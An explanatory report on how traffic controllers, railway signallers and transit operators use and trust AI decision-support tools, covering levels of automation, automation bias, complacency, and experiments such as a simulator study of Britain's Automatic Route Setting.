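# Human-AI collaboration and trust in traffic and transit control

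## What traffic controllers do and what AI tools recommend to them

Traffic control is the work of keeping vehicles that share a network safely apart and moving. Air traffic controllers, railway signallers and dispatchers, road traffic managers and public transport controllers mostly do it from control rooms, where they follow the traffic on screens and act on it through radio, signals and signs. Software has given them displays and alarms for decades, and increasingly it also predicts where problems will arise and proposes responses. A *decision support tool* is software that informs, ranks or recommends actions. The *operator* is the person in the control room who acts on the traffic, and a *recommendation* is a specific action that the tool proposes and the operator can accept, change or reject.

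Even with good software, operators can make bad decisions by following a wrong recommendation or rejecting a sound one. Whether they do depends heavily on how much time they have, what they can check, and how serious a mistake would be, all of which vary widely between control rooms.

### Separating aircraft and managing their flow

An air traffic controller manages one block of airspace, called a sector. The screen shows each aircraft as a moving symbol with a label for its callsign, altitude and speed. The controller's first duty is to keep aircraft apart. In en-route airspace, any two aircraft must usually be at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

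Two jets flying head-on at the same height, at 450 knots each, close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so at sixty miles apart they are four minutes from meeting. A typical recommendation at that moment is to turn one of them ten degrees right. If the pilot turns at once, the two pass just over five miles apart. If the pilot turns a minute later, they pass less than four miles apart, and the controller needs a sharper turn. In the time available, the controller has to notice the conflict, choose which aircraft to move, check that the turn does not create a conflict with a third, give the instruction by radio and listen to the pilot read it back. This leaves the controller between a few seconds and a few minutes to judge the advice.

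Flow managers work further ahead than controllers. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three stages: strategic planning, years to months before a flight; pre-tactical work, days to hours before it; and tactical work, while aircraft are flying. The paper was written for AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI in power grids, railways and air traffic. The flow manager compares the traffic forecast for each sector with the sector's capacity. The main constraint on that capacity is how much traffic controllers can monitor on the day, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). A typical recommendation is to split a busy sector into an upper and a lower half from two o'clock, with a controller for each. Supervisors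 now make that choice using information scattered over several systems. Some flow planning happens up to seven days ahead, which gives people time to check a recommendation in detail. A controller with two converging jets doesn't have that time, so evidence from one job is of little use in judging the other.

### Setting routes and reordering trains

A signaller's display shows the track layout, the sections that trains occupy, and the state of points and signals. The signaller sets a route for each train, and this moves the points and then clears the signal. A safety system called the interlocking blocks any route that conflicts with one already set, so a poor choice of train order normally causes delay rather than a collision.

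Dispatchers watch a wider area and decide what to do when trains run late, though some railways give both jobs to one person. They can change a train's speed, route or platform, or the order in which trains pass a given point. Swiss Federal Railways alone has more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and it carried about 1.32 million passengers a day in 2023. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues give a timescale of minutes for emergency decisions, and minutes to a few hours for adjustments such as rerouting around an obstruction. They also point out that the effects of a local decision can spread through the whole traffic flow.

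In a hypothetical example, two lines merge at a junction and then share a track with nowhere to overtake. A local train that is on time will reach the junction at 10:03, and an express that is already late will reach it at 10:04. If the local goes first, the express catches up with it and loses six minutes. If the express goes first, the local waits at the signal until 10:07 and loses four minutes. A tool might recommend sending the express first.

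For power grids, the same paper describes a "last time to decide", which is the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time the action takes. The idea also applies at the junction. If the local's driver must see a caution signal by 10:01 to stop, and the signaller needs a minute to change the routes, the last time to decide is 10:00. After that, the local goes first whether or not the signaller agrees with the recommendation.

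### Responding to road incidents

A road operator works from camera pictures, detector readings and reports from police and drivers. The Federal Highway Administration's *Decision Support for Traffic Management Systems* (2021), a survey of American practice, divides the work into four stages: monitor the network, predict its state, propose responses, then select and implement one. In an incident, this means confirming that something has happened, finding out which lanes it blocks, estimating how long it will last, and then setting signs, speed limits and traffic signals or sending a patrol. The first response takes minutes, though the incident may last for hours.

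A typical recommendation is a diversion plan, in which signs upstream direct drivers to a parallel road and the signals along that road give the diverted traffic more green time. An air traffic controller can instruct a pilot and a rail signal can stop a train, but a road operator can mostly only influence drivers, who may ignore the signs. This makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a plan was bad or too few drivers followed it.

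### Regulating metro and bus services

A public transport controller sees where each vehicle is, how early or late it is and how large the gap is to the vehicle in front. On a frequent service, the gaps matter more to passengers than the timetable does, and they are unstable. A late bus has more passengers to pick up, so it spends longer at each stop and falls further behind, while the bus behind it has fewer and catches up. Controllers counter this by holding vehicles, turning them back before the terminus, letting them skip stops or adding a spare vehicle. A bus controller usually has several minutes to decide what to do, but on a metro with trains every two minutes, the controller has only seconds to decide whether to hold a train at the platform.

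AI tools typically recommend holding a bus at a stop. Suppose a bus is six minutes behind the one in front and ten minutes ahead of the next. Holding it for two minutes makes both gaps eight minutes. If passengers arrive steadily at one a minute, those who arrive during a gap of *h* minutes wait a total of *h*²/2 minutes, so the total wait at each stop ahead falls from 68 passenger-minutes to 64. But if 20 people are already on board, the hold delays them by a total of 40 passenger-minutes. It therefore saves time overall only if the more even gaps last for more than ten stops, and a controller who knows that the bus has six stops left should refuse it.

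### How tools produce advice, and how the advice goes wrong

**Fixed rules.** The simplest tools apply rules that people have written down or drawn from past records. Maryland's highway agency has a rules engine for choosing warning signs. Once an operator has verified an incident, the software looks at every sign upstream, keeps those from which a driver could reach the incident with only a few turns, scores them and presents a ranked list with draft messages. The operator picks the signs and edits the text. A separate decision tree in Maryland sorts incidents by expected duration: under 30 minutes, 30 to 120, or more than 120. A fatal collision involving two vehicles goes into the longest class unless an earlier rule has already caught it. (Britain's Automatic Route Setting, which sets train routes from the timetable, is a railway relative.)

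Rules fail in cases their writers did not foresee. For example, sending the faster train through a junction first works on most days, but not when that train has to stop just beyond the junction.

**Optimisation.** An optimising tool has a model of the network, a set of possible actions and an objective, which is a quantity to minimise or maximise. If the objective is to minimise total train delay, the tool recommends sending the express through the junction first, because that delays the local by four minutes, while sending the local first delays the express by six. If the objective is instead to minimise total passenger delay, with 500 people on the local and 200 on the express, the tool recommends sending the local first, because that causes 1,200 passenger-minutes of delay rather than 2,000. Both calculations are correct, but the first ignores the number of passengers, and neither accounts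 for a missed connection or a driver about to run out of permitted hours.

The tool for Interstate 15 in San Diego combines rules with simulation. The rules generate several response plans, and the simulation predicts how the corridor would perform under each one 15 and 30 minutes ahead. The operator then chooses a plan, with a figure beside each for the number of people moved through the corridor. Anyone judging by that figure alone would miss a queue building up outside a school. Time also limits optimisation. Rescheduling trains across a real network is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, so a tool that must answer within a minute often offers a good plan rather than the best one.

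**Machine learning** software derives its behaviour from examples or from trial and error. Some tools learn to make predictions, such as forecasting flight delays from historical records. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, usually in a simulated network, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In rail, Leyli-abadi and colleagues count Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistant among the efforts to use machine learning. A reward is a kind of objective, so a learning system can leave out the same things as an optimiser.

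Tools that learn from data can fail in a way other tools do not, when they meet situations unlike their training data. A tool that learned from two years of normal timetables may have little to go on when a flood forces a temporary one. It can still produce a recommendation, which looks the same on screen as any other. A gap between training data and real conditions can also have ordinary causes, as it did with Tennessee's tool for Interstate 24, which sets variable speed limits and recommends responses to incidents. Castro and Barbour (2025) explain in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* that the developers trained the first version on simulated traffic because construction delays kept the roadside equipment out of service until June 2023. The agency reports that the software now learns from real traffic. It presents recommendations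 in seconds, while simulation-based tools need minutes. By the agency's own evaluation, the speed limit system gave correct warnings 88 per cent of the time. The evaluation did not cover diversion routing, because work on the parallel roads finished too late.

Bad data can spoil all three methods. The Dallas corridor tool needed quarterly updates of road names, speed limits, bus routes and response plans, and the Federal Highway Administration warns that out-of-date data could lead a tool to make traffic worse. In the junction example, suppose that because of a faulty position report, the controller doesn't know the express will arrive at 10:09. Sending the express first would then delay the local by nine minutes, while sending the local first would delay the express by about one.

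Operators can spot some of these faults more easily than others. A signaller can learn a rule and notice when it does not fit. She can know what an optimiser counts, even if she cannot redo the calculation in her head. A learned model's reasoning is often opaque to its users, as is the case with air traffic tools according to the 2024 position paper by Mussi and colleagues. With any of these tools, she may be unable to detect a wrong position report unless she has a second source, such as a call from the driver.

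### Trust, reliance and the names of their failures

*Trust* is the operator's belief that the tool will do its job, an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See add that trust matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The signaller at the junction cannot verify every arrival time, and she will have to answer for the delay. Lee and See trace trust to three kinds of knowledge: how the tool has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A signaller who knows only that the tool has usually been right has knowledge of its performance. If she also knows that it counts trains and not passengers, she can predict that it will go wrong in the rush hour.

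*Reliance* is what the operator does with the tool's output. For example, the junction's log shows that at 09:58 the tool recommended letting the express go first, and at 09:59 the signaller set that route.

A signaller can rely on a tool too much or too little. Suppose the driver of the express has phoned to say that a faulty door will hold the train for ten minutes at the next station, on the shared track. The tool has no record of the call, so it still recommends "express first". That advice is now wrong, and accepting it is *over-reliance*. It is also over-reliance if the signaller leaves the routes alone because the tool raised no alert about the two trains when it should have. *Under-reliance* is rejecting, ignoring or switching off a tool whose output is sound. With no door fault and few people on either train, "express first" is good advice, and a signaller who sends the local first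 because the tool was wrong last Tuesday adds two minutes of delay overall.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and rejection of it *disuse*, and both terms remain common. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, note that research has often found operators doing both. Misuse in this sense implies no bad intent, and it need not imply fault. If the driver had never phoned, the signaller would have accepted a wrong recommendation that nobody in her position could have caught, and the remedy would have been to correct the data rather than retrain her.

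*Calibration* is how well trust matches what the tool can do in the current situation. Trust that exceeds the tool's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Lee and See add two refinements that matter in a control room, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the tool's capability changes. A tool might order trains correctly 95% of the time on normal days and 60% of the time during engineering work. A signaller whose confidence barely changes between the two has poor resolution, even if her average confidence is about right. Specificity is how well trust distinguishes between the tool's functions and between different times. She may have good reason to trust the tool's arrival times but not its choice of platforms, and to trust neither while a track detector is out.

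*Automation bias* and *complacency* are two ways operators rely too much on a tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the tool's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The signaller sees "express first", does not look at the note about the driver's call, and sets the route. Without the door fault, the same habit would have produced the right order and nobody would have noticed it. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. After three quiet weeks, the signaller compares only one recommendation in fifty with the train positions, although engineering work has begun and the tool now makes far more errors. Checking one in fifty could be sensible for a tool that almost never makes errors and whose errors cause delays of only seconds.

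Complacency in this sense is a behaviour, and a personality questionnaire may not reveal it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, conducted outside traffic control. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers.

### Where trust and reliance part

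Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Workload, time pressure, the operator's understanding of the traffic, and confidence in their own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

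Suppose a signaller distrusts the tool because it has been wrong twice this week. She would like to check its recommendation by ringing the driver of the express, but the call takes ninety seconds and she has one minute to decide. She also has a second train waiting for a route and a track worker on the other line, so she accepts the recommendation. In the log, her decision looks the same as that of a colleague who trusts the tool completely. If the recommendation is wrong, training her to be more sceptical will not help, because she was already sceptical. She needed an earlier recommendation, a quicker way to check it, or less to do.

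Operators may also trust a tool but not use it, because they have no time or because the effort outweighs the benefit. For example, a dispatcher may reschedule trains faster by hand if the tool first requires her to type in the details of a broken-down train. Operators who trust a tool may also choose not to use it because they have more confidence in their own abilities.

Castro and Barbour list, as one goal for the Tennessee tool, that operators modify or ignore only a low percentage of its suggested responses. A low percentage would not by itself show that the tool is working. It could mean that operators are rightly accepting good advice, but also that they have stopped checking it or are too busy to object.

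## Dividing the work between operator and tool

Whether an operator has time to check a recommendation depends partly on what other work the designers have left her. Tennessee's motorway tool sets speed limits by itself but only recommends responses to incidents, so an operator there supervises the speed limits and decides how to respond to incidents. Readers learn little about her role from the label "automated", because the role differs between tasks. Designers have to divide the work task by task, and then stage by stage within each task.

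### A procedure for dividing the work

Early scales rated automation on a single line from fully manual to fully automatic. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale had ten levels. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens instead split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own *level of automation*, which is how much of it the machine performs.

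In gathering information, a tool with a low level of automation helps to collect data, and one with a high level filters the data so that the operator no longer sees all of it. In analysis, a low-level tool extrapolates from incoming data, while a higher-level one combines several measurements into one value. The level of automation in decisions rises as the tool leaves the operator fewer options, and the level in actions rises as the tool takes over more of the physical work.

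A designer can apply the model in four steps:

1. List the operator's tasks, including telephone calls, record-keeping and anything that happens only during disruption.
2. For each task, write down what information, analysis, decisions and actions it needs, and who or what provides them today. Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, asked eight questions of this kind at nine British signal boxes.
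3. Choose a level of automation for each stage of each task.
4. Read the levels side by side, first for a normal day and then for a bad one, and check that the work left over makes a job one person can do.

For the third step, Leyli-abadi and colleagues conclude that the right division differs between industries and between situations within one industry. A high level of automation makes sense where the tool receives all the information the stage needs, and where somebody can notice and reverse a mistake in time. At the junction where the express meets the local train, a machine can gather the trains' positions from sensors in the track. But the driver's call about the faulty door reaches only the signaller. Unless she can quickly enter what the driver said, the tool should not make the final decision on which train goes first.

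The choice of which stages to automate also affects workload. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, cite a 2006 study by Kaber and colleagues, based on a task related to air traffic control, in which automating the gathering and acting stages reduced workload most. They suggest that automating analysis and decisions may save less work because operators keep making their own decisions to compare with the machine's. Since this comparison is also how operators check the tool, a designer who expects automated decisions to save a lot of work may be expecting operators to stop checking them.

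### The Rail Automation Model

The published scales did not fit railways well. One scale covered both gathering and analysing information, and another covered both deciding and acting, but a system can have a high level of automation in one stage and a low level in the next. Balfe and her co-authors therefore gave each stage its own five-level scale and called the result the Rail Automation Model.

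| Level | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Person collects everything | Person does all the analysis | Person makes every decision | Person carries out every action |
| Low | Person collects it with help from IT | Computer identifies what needs attention now | Computer helps to keep decisions safe | Computer reduces physical effort |
| Medium | Person and computer share the work | Computer adds a basic forecast | Computer applies simple rules to competing demands | Computer carries out actions that need no decision |
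| High | Computer supplies most of it | Computer adds an advanced forecast | Computer settles complex conflicts in normal conditions | Computer carries out most actions |
| Full | Computer collects everything | Computer forecasts from all the relevant data | Computer settles complex conflicts in all conditions | Computer carries out every action |

British signallers who work at screens use three configurations. Under manual control, the signaller selects a route for every train, and motors move the points. With *auto-routes*, she sets up a path once and every train that arrives at its start follows it. If a train has to go another way, she cancels the auto-route and sets a different one. With Automatic Route Setting (ARS), the software chooses and sets routes using the timetable. The next table shows the division of work in each configuration.

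| Task | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate and identify the train | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Recognise that it has arrived | Signaller | Machine | Machine |
| Check its route, timing and conflicts | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Decide its route | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Check that the route is safe | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Decide when to set the route | Signaller | Machine | Machine |
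| Set the route | Signaller | Machine | Machine |

All three configurations rate high for gathering information, because the screens supply most of what the signaller needs. For deciding, manual control and auto-routes both rate low, because the interlocking rejects unsafe routes but doesn't help the signaller choose between safe ones. ARS rates much higher. For acting, the rating rises from manual control to auto-routes to ARS. Auto-routes therefore remove much of the signaller's work but leave the difficult choices to her.

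These ratings depend on which tasks the designer lists. In her 2010 thesis, Balfe rated an ARS workstation only medium for acting, because signallers still had to telephone drivers, station staff and each other. The later scale omits those calls, and ARS scores higher on it. A designer who copied the later table unchanged would also omit the calls, which become more frequent when trains stop running.

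### Working beside Automatic Route Setting

ARS went into service at London's Liverpool Street in the late 1980s, and by 2010 eleven British signalling centres were using it. Each day it downloads the timetable for its area. As a train enters the area, ARS sets the route ahead of it. It also compares all the trains in the area to find any that need the same track, in the same or opposite directions, or tracks that cross. When two trains need conflicting routes at the same time, ARS calculates a weighted delay for each option from the trains' priorities, how late they are and their next timetabled movements. It then sets the route that causes the least delay.

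The calculation leaves out some things that signallers consider. For example, the developers programmed ARS before the British railway introduced a penalty for trains that arrive five or more minutes late. Suppose one train is three minutes late, another is twelve minutes late, and one must wait. Holding the first would delay it by another three minutes, and holding the second would delay it by another four. If the trains have equal priority, holding the first adds less delay, but it also makes that train late enough for a penalty. The second train has already incurred one, so a signaller might well hold it instead.

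ARS repeats its calculation every ten seconds and acts on the result immediately. A signaller can ask why a train is waiting, but the answer may be out of date half a minute later. She cannot find out what ARS will do in five minutes, because it has not calculated that. Balfe rated ARS on her 2010 scales at four out of five for decision-making but only two for analysis, and questioned whether such a high level of decision-making was appropriate without more analysis and feedback to support it. For a new tool, it may be better to develop conflict forecasting before conflict resolution, since a forecast gives the signaller time to act.

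In Balfe's interviews, signallers described watching the approaches to junctions, where automatic route setting (ARS) has choices to make, and paying much less attention to plain track, where it has none. They watch particular trains that tend to cause trouble. They also anticipate how the whole screen should look at their next glance, so they can spot a train that has failed to move.

A signaller can overrule ARS by routing one train by hand or by switching ARS off in part of her area. The most common method is to place a *reminder* on a signal, which stops ARS from setting a route to or from it. She has to place it early. One signaller, filmed while explaining this technique, was still applying his reminders when ARS set the route he was trying to prevent.

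Reminders are a safety measure that began as caps signallers placed over levers to stop themselves from sending a train towards a blockage or people working on the track. A signaller who uses them all day to change the order of trains gets used to removing them, and may remove one that is protecting somebody. This problem arose because the division of work left the decisions to ARS without giving the signaller a convenient way to influence them. Balfe suggests giving signallers a separate control for steering ARS, with a different name and appearance.

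ARS also has contingency plans that route all trains around a blockage. Balfe found no signaller who seemed to have used one. The plans rarely matched the actual blockage, and nobody had time to look them up during a disruption. Signallers did use ARS's ready-made timetables for single trains, because they could type in a code for a freight train and leave ARS to route it.

### Six signallers take over from the software

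Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared the three configurations in a simulator experiment that was part of Balfe's doctoral research. The participants were six male signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. Each worked three half-hour runs, one per configuration, in varying order. After 15 minutes of normal traffic, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it for the remaining 15 minutes. He rated his workload aloud every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored the run against the timetable.

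| Mean result | ARS | Auto-routes | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score (per cent) | 84.8 | 81.8 | 75.2 |
| Workload before the closure | 1.77 | 3.31 | 4.40 |
| Workload after the closure | 3.69 | 4.37 | 5.52 |

Scores were highest on average and most consistent with ARS, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 5.0 for auto-routes. But the difference between the ARS and auto-route averages was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. Auto-routes, which do not resolve conflicts, achieved about two-thirds of ARS's improvement over manual control. Balfe and colleagues conclude that a mid-level system may bring much of the benefit at lower cost and complexity.

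When the platform closed, workload rose by 1.92 points with ARS and by 1.12 under manual control. Under manual control, signallers were already routing every train and continued to do so. With ARS, they had spent much of the quiet period sitting back and watching, and now had to place reminders around the closed platform, route some trains by hand and take in more information to keep up with the traffic. Balfe and colleagues think the steep rise may reflect the mental effort of becoming involved again. They compare it with *clumsy automation*, which helps most when there is little to do and least when there is a lot.

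Even after the closure, average workload with ARS was lower than it had been under manual control before the closure. ARS went on routing trains in the rest of the area, so the experiment gives no reason to switch it off during a disruption, but it does suggest caution about staffing. A manager who saw only the 1.77 might give each signaller twice as much railway to look after, but that figure came from the easy half of the run, before the closure, and doesn't measure workload during a disruption.

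The rise in workload also affects when a tool should hand over, because the signaller has to understand the traffic again before it is too late to decide. If understanding it takes her two minutes and changing the routes takes one, the tool needs to alert her at least three minutes before the driver must see the signal, and earlier if she is likely to be on the telephone.

With six participants, the experiment could easily have missed uncommon problems. If one signaller in ten loses track of the traffic when taking over, a random sample of six has a 53 per cent chance of including no such person. These six also knew the area well and were used to running it by hand, so their results are weak evidence of how a recruit who has mostly watched ARS run it would perform. The researchers kept telephone calls to a minimum, although calls are a large part of many real disruptions. They could not separate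 performance before the closure from performance after it, and they did not measure how often ARS made poor choices during the disruption. Because a researcher announced the closure, the experiment did not test whether a signaller would notice unprompted that ARS had gone wrong.

### Who acts first, and who can object

Suppliers do not always make clear which decisions a tool leaves to the operator. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes demonstrations in Sweden of tools that "automatically propose or implement corrective actions in real time". A dispatcher's job is very different if the tool implements actions rather than just proposing them, so a buyer should ask which it does for each type of action.

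**The tool recommends an action, and nothing happens until the operator approves it.** This suits decisions that are hard to reverse and leave time for checking. For example, a tool may recommend splitting an air traffic sector at two o'clock, when the supervisor may know that the extra controller this requires has gone home ill. The arrangement works badly when recommendations come faster than the operator can judge them, because the operator then starts approving them automatically. It also fails if the operator is busy elsewhere and a good recommendation expires before they respond.

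A tool can also offer several plans instead of one. GridOptions, a tool in a power grid control room, shows operators different plans for relieving overloaded lines, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this uses the operator's expertise better than offering a single plan to accept or reject, and that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they report no experiment testing this. Comparing plans takes time, so the approach suits flow planning better than separating aircraft.

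**The tool acts unless the person vetoes it.** A bus tool might announce that it will hold the number 12 for two minutes unless the controller cancels within 30 seconds. This is reasonable when decisions are frequent, mistakes are small and the next decision can correct them. But silence counts as agreement, even if the controller was dealing with a fight on another bus. The controller also needs a warning before the tool acts. ARS gives none, so signallers have to guess what it will do and block it in advance.

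Balfe cites a 1999 study in which aircraft pilots strongly preferred automation that waited for their consent, except when workload was high. Then they preferred automation that acted unless they objected. But busy people are also the least likely to notice an action they should veto. If a tool switches to acting unless the operator objects when workload is high, its designers should limit it to actions that the operator can safely miss.

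**The person makes a plan and the tool checks it for problems.** For example, a dispatcher decides to send a train to platform 4, and the tool warns her that the platform is too short. Because she has already thought about the problem, she should be better able to judge the warning. This pattern suits work she would have to plan anyway, if there is still time to change the plan. If the tool lacks information that she has, it will give warnings about good plans, and she may learn to dismiss them. She may also treat the absence of a warning as proof that her plan is sound.

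An experiment in another field shows that having the person answer before the tool does not guarantee better results. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, report a test in which people had between six and ten seconds to recognise objects in road traffic, with help from a neural network trained on 15,000 labelled images. About 20 per cent of answers were wrong when the network marked the objects first and the person checked them, compared with about 30 per cent when the person answered first and the network then prompted a second look at any disagreement. (One summary table reverses these figures, but the detailed results and the discussion both support them.) The paper gives no details of the participants, and naming an object in a few seconds is very different from planning train movements. Söffker and Shyshova also say it is unclear whether the network-first order did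 better because people were less critical of its answers. Since the network was usually right, people could have scored well by simply agreeing with it, a habit that would do harm with a tool that is often wrong.

**The tool acts within limits that people have set.** Auto-routes work this way, as does software that changes speed limits within a permitted range. This pattern can save the most work because the operator decides in advance what the tool may do and then leaves it alone. It suits simple, repetitive actions with limits that both the tool and the operator can recognise. But if a signaller forgets to cancel an auto-route, the tool sends a train with a different destination the usual way. A limit can also become unsuitable when conditions change, as when snow makes a minimum speed too high.

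In the most automated arrangement that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, the operator combines simple automatic functions to do a larger task. The researchers want the system to be able to fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault, so that people can intervene in detail. For example, a signaller should be able to take over one junction without taking over every route in her area.

### EASA's levels and the choice between separate duties and a shared plan

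EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, classifies machine-learning tools in Issue 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper* (2024), which is guidance, not law. The classification depends mainly on how much authority the tool has. Level 1 is assistance to a person, Level 2 is *human-AI teaming*, and Level 3 is advanced automation. Each has an A and a B:

- **1A:** the tool helps the person to gather or analyse information. In a hypothetical flow management room, it highlights a sector that will be too busy at two o'clock.
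- **1B:** it helps the person to decide. It recommends splitting the sector in two.
- **2A, cooperation:** it helps the person to reach her own goal, and can carry out actions under her direction. She tells it to split the sector, and it makes the necessary changes.
- **2B, collaboration:** person and tool pursue a shared goal, and the tool can make and carry out some decisions under her supervision. It rearranges sectors through the afternoon, while she watches and changes the arrangement when she disagrees.
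- **3A:** the tool has authority to decide and act, and a person steps in when it alerts her.
- **3B:** no person is involved.

A tool can use recent technology and still have little authority. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a language model that writes possible accident scenarios for safety analysts. Its developers place it at Level 1A because an expert reviews every scenario before it enters any document used for certification. ARS is decades older, but its authority over routes is closer to Level 2B, although EASA's scheme does not cover railways.

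Cooperation and collaboration call for different designs. In cooperation, the person and the tool do separate parts of the work. They may divide it by area, as when a signaller switches ARS off around one station, or by train, as when she routes one freight train by hand and leaves the rest to ARS. Both must work to the same boundary, but neither needs to track everything the other does. In the simulator experiment, signallers dealt with the closed platform while ARS ran the unaffected part of the area.

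When the operator and the tool share a plan, both work on the same decisions and either can change them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a form of joint control in which person and machine can each observe, decide and act independently. They note that this requires two-way communication, so that each can track who is doing what, when and how. Without it, a dispatcher might hold an express for a connecting train while the tool, with no record of her reason, gives the platform to another train. Even with good communication, each may leave a problem for the other to solve.

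The choice between separate duties and a shared plan depends largely on how many decisions on one side affect the other. If a branch line sends one train an hour into the main station, the operator and the tool can each run one of the two areas, with an agreed time for each arrival. If twenty trains an hour cross between the areas, nearly every decision on one side changes the other, and separate duties would require constant coordination. A shared plan then works better, but only if the tool plans far enough ahead for the operator to see and change its upcoming decisions. ARS could not work this way because it chooses each route only when setting it.

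## How operators come to follow wrong recommendations

An operator may go along with a tool that is wrong even when she has the time and authority to overrule it. If an air traffic tool resolves a conflict by recommending a turn towards a third aircraft, and the controller gives that instruction, she makes what psychologists call a *commission error*. If the tool fails to flag two converging aircraft and she doesn't notice them either, she makes an *omission error*.

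A wrong recommendation gives the controller something to check. She can look along the suggested heading and see a third aircraft there. When an alert is missing, nothing prompts her to look, and she will find the conflict only if she keeps scanning the sector as she would without the tool. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They examined how people respond to the first failure after repeated correct output, which is how operators with a good tool are likely to encounter either problem. A trial that includes only wrong recommendations would not measure how well operators find what the tool misses.

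### When no alert appears

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers worked in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and take primary responsibility for staying clear of nearby aircraft. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

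Controllers did better on that conflict by hand, so its difficulty alone cannot explain why they did worse with the aid. But a result for one conflict is little evidence of how often this would happen in a normal shift. The effect might also be smaller in ordinary control, where controllers give the instructions themselves and so have more reason to keep track of each aircraft.

A controller can come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the sector is safe. Each time the aid flags a conflict she would have found anyway, she learns that her own search added little. Suppose there is a conflict one in ten times she looks at the screen, and the aid flags 95 per cent of conflicts and never gives a false alert. When no alert appears, the chance of a conflict is 0.005 ÷ 0.905, or about one in 180. She has reason to be reassured, but over several hundred such occasions she should still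 expect the aid to miss one or two conflicts.

A tool can improve average performance and still make operators worse at finding the problems it misses. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) combined 34 comparisons from 12 experiments on imperfect automation. Only one, by Rovira and Parasuraman, used certified air traffic controllers. The controllers' performance improved by 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect, with an aid that detected every conflict but gave a false alert one time in four. It improved by 0.07, almost nothing, with an aid that gave no false alerts but missed a third of the conflicts.

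Such an average can hide a drop in detection. Suppose controllers working alone detect 90 of every 100 conflicts. With an aid that flags 67 of them, they detect all 67 but only 23 of the other 33. Their total is still 90, but detection of the conflicts the aid missed has fallen from 90 per cent to 70. Rovira and Parasuraman's average does not show whether this happened in their experiment. A buyer who sees only an average for a tool should ask for separate detection rates for the conflicts it flags and those it misses.

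The same problem affects rules of thumb about how accurate a tool must be. Rein and colleagues estimated that automation starts to improve performance when it is right about 65 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 72 per cent. The only two experiments in which an aid made performance worse came from one research group and used similar flying tasks. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested 24 participants in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*. They likewise concluded that a tool recommending ways to resolve conflicts would help in both light and heavy traffic, despite its errors, if its reliability was above a threshold. These findings are compatible with Metzger and Parasuraman's, because a tool can help overall and still make its own failures harder to catch.

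An older experiment found almost no loss of detection. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) asked 40 university students with no air traffic training to watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, and the students had to find pairs at the same altitude on the same path. Half the students had an aid that flagged 22 of the 24 pairs, and the experimenters had warned them that it would miss a few.

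The 20 students with the aid found 35 of the 40 pairs it missed (two for each student), and the students without it found 36 of the same 40. But the aid slowed students down early in the session, when they took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice a pair it had missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for those without it. In the extra time, two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each would get three and a half nautical miles closer. By the end of the two hours the unaided students had slowed down too, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

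These students monitored a single screen, responded to about nine events every half-hour and took no telephone calls. Unlike a working controller, they had few other tasks competing for their attention, and this may be why they noticed nearly as much with the aid as without it.

### Where the operator's attention goes

Complacency seems to occur when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. Suppose a signaller has found a tool's train order correct every time she has checked it this week. If a driver calls when she is about to check it again, she can see more benefit in answering the call. After many such choices, she may hardly check the tool at all, without having decided to stop.

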